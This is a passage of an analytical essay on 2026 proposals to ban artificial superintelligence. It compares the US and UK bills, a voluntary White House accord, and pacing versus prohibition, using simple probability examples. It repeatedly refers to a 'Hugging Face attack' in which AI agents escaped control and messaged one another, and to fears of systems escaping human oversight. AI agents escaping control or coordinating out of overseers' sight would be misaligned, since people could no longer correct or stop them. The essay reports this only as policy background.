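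Under the bill, people who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its permission to operate. Several AI company employees still endorsed it. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and did not want anyone to play "such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present course.

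The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress in which Sanders and Casar introduced it. On 3 November Democrats won both chambers, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, called for a pause and a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. But the new Congress does not sit until January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then expire. The sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs, persuade the many Democrats who have not endorsed it and overcome a likely presidential veto.

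FLI responded to the midterm results with a statement headed "The pro-human movement is winning", but the election is weak evidence of that. Voters also opposed AI data centres in ballots held the same day, but Tom's Hardware notes that higher electricity bills and noise were among their reasons, so those votes don't necessarily reflect opinions about superintelligence.

### Trump and the voluntary accord

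Trump has refused to slow AI down. Asked about controls after the Hugging Face attack, he said "I don't want to restrict", and in September he told the United Nations that the United States would only encourage superintelligence. Given how he uses the word, he may not have meant the technology FLI wants to prohibit. According to The Standard, his Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring licences for new models before release, so it also rules out Tegmark's "FDA for AI" while it stands.

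On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The auditors might find dangerous faults, but the accord does not limit what companies may build or require anyone to stop.

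The accord follows a June order, described in ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Together, the accord and the order give officials and auditors more information than they had in 2023. But they still let each company move as fast as its rivals, the situation Tegmark blames for the race.

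### Why isn't pacing enough for the campaigners?

Pacing would delay superintelligence, while a prohibition would bar anyone from building it. Officials could use the same measures for either purpose, such as a compute cap that slows development for a few years or stops it. But a company that supports pacing can still plan to build superintelligence, and a prohibition would force it to change that goal.

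Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, rejects pacing. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He wants strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and use their control of the chip supply to deter other countries from building it, without a global regulator. They would not restrict other AI development.

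The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it. Its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed FLI's 2025 statement. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* describes the group's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Under this plan, companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Outsiders could then check the companies' safety work, and governments would have longer to prepare for unemployment and concentrated power.

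A made-up example shows when a delay helps. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding a way to control superintelligence. If somebody builds it in three years, the chance that they find the method first is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If governments delay it for 14 years, from 2026 to 2040, the chance becomes

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

Miotti's claim that slowing down would do nothing is too strong in this case. But if the yearly chance is only 0.5%, the results are about 1.5% and 7%, and the delay mostly postpones the disaster.

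A prohibition could last until researchers succeeded, but it might also break down. If r is the yearly chance of finding the method and q is the yearly chance that the prohibition collapses and somebody builds superintelligence, the chance that the method comes first is

r / (r + (1 − r)q)

With r and q both at 5%, this is about 51%, the same as for a delay to 2040. If q is 1%, it is about 84%. The case for prohibition over a long delay therefore depends on how long a prohibition would last, and on whether a slowdown would last any better. The calculation also assumes that safety research goes equally fast under both policies. Researchers who need stronger models to study would expect it to go faster under a slowdown.

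FLI falls between these positions. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called pacing "welcome" but asked every country to do more: require licenses before development and before release, impose liability, bar unsafe companies from its market, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. He did not repeat the word "prohibition" here, but his licensing rule would have much the same effect, because nobody can yet guarantee control of a superintelligence.

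Sanders has a simpler objection to pacing. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, he compared the race to driving towards a cliff, where a driver should brake rather than slow down a little. The comparison works if we know that the cliff is there. The AI Futures Project thinks that with enough time people might build a way down.

### What explains the shift?

The campaigns, the summer's incidents and the growing ability of AI systems could each explain why politicians began proposing bans in 2026.

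Politicians cite the incidents more often than any other reason. Sanders and Casar described the Hugging Face attack at length in their announcement and quoted the agents' messages to one another, but did not mention FLI's 2025 statement. Sobel began his case for a ban with the same attack, and ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they asked for faster votes on AI bills. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) also linked the American and British bills to fears of systems escaping human control.

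However, some politicians wanted a ban months before the incidents, so the incidents cannot have started the demand for one. On 8 January a member of the House of Lords called on Britain to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and to push for an international prohibition, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In another debate three weeks later (also transcribed by Parallel Parliament), Lord Hunt described a growing coalition of experts, industry leaders, citizens and groups such as ControlAI. He added that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed.

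Sanders was worried before the summer too. His office's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026) cited warnings from experts and industry leaders about catastrophic consequences. His ally Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez gave different reasons in his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, including surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. Between March and September, Sanders moved from seeking a moratorium on new data centers to seeking a ban on superintelligence. The incidents are a likely reason for that change, though his underlying fear predated them.

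The best evidence that campaigners influenced legislation comes from Britain. ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill and had already worked with him on an amendment to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, as the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* records. By his own account, he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in supporting the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Without ControlAI, Sobel might still have proposed something after the attack, but probably not this bill.

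FLI's influence is less direct. Miotti cites its 2025 statement as proof of political momentum, so at least one campaigner has found it useful for persuading others. FLI also gave Sanders a platform at the Pro-Human Assembly, but the assembly did not prompt his bill, which he had announced 12 days earlier. ControlAI has shared a draft American bill with congressional offices from both parties, but this does not show that Sanders and Casar used it. The pause on advanced AI that they propose goes well beyond what Miotti says he wants.

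Campaigners can also assume that one event caused another because it came first. Miotti suggests that the 70 British politicians signed the letter because of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned three days earlier with a warning about extinction. Coxon may have persuaded some of them, but many British politicians had already joined ControlAI's campaign, and Sobel had introduced his bill before the letter appeared.

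Growing capability is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. GPT-4 could not have carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents are partly a result of better AI. Burnham said in November that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Casar contrasted the first version of ChatGPT with models that he thinks nobody can properly control. Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned in November that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Researchers' estimates had risen by December 2024, before the 2025 statement and the incidents, which suggests that capability or the earlier campaign caused the rise.

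Polls could help to separate the three, but only if pollsters asked similar people the same question before and after each event. FLI's poll, in which 64% opposed superhuman AI at least until somebody had proved it safe, ended 17 days before FLI released the 2025 statement, so the statement cannot have created that opposition. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, published the following June, 63% preferred a temporary ban to no regulation. The figures are close, but the questions are too different to show that opinion did not change, and both polls came before the July attack.

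Comparing countries might be more informative, because news of the attack reached every parliament but ControlAI and FLI are active in only some of them. If bans appear mainly where campaigners had already met politicians, that would suggest the campaigns contributed. If bans are just as common elsewhere, the incidents or growing AI capability would be better explanations. Lobbying records, early drafts of bills and interviews with legislative staff could show who first suggested a ban and when.

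On present evidence, the incidents best explain why so many politicians acted in September, and they almost certainly caused the companies' pauses. ControlAI's influence accounts for much of the British bill's content. FLI probably made a prohibition easier to propose by showing that Bannon, Rice and leading AI scientists would all sign a statement calling for one, but no sponsor of either bill has publicly cited the statement as the reason.
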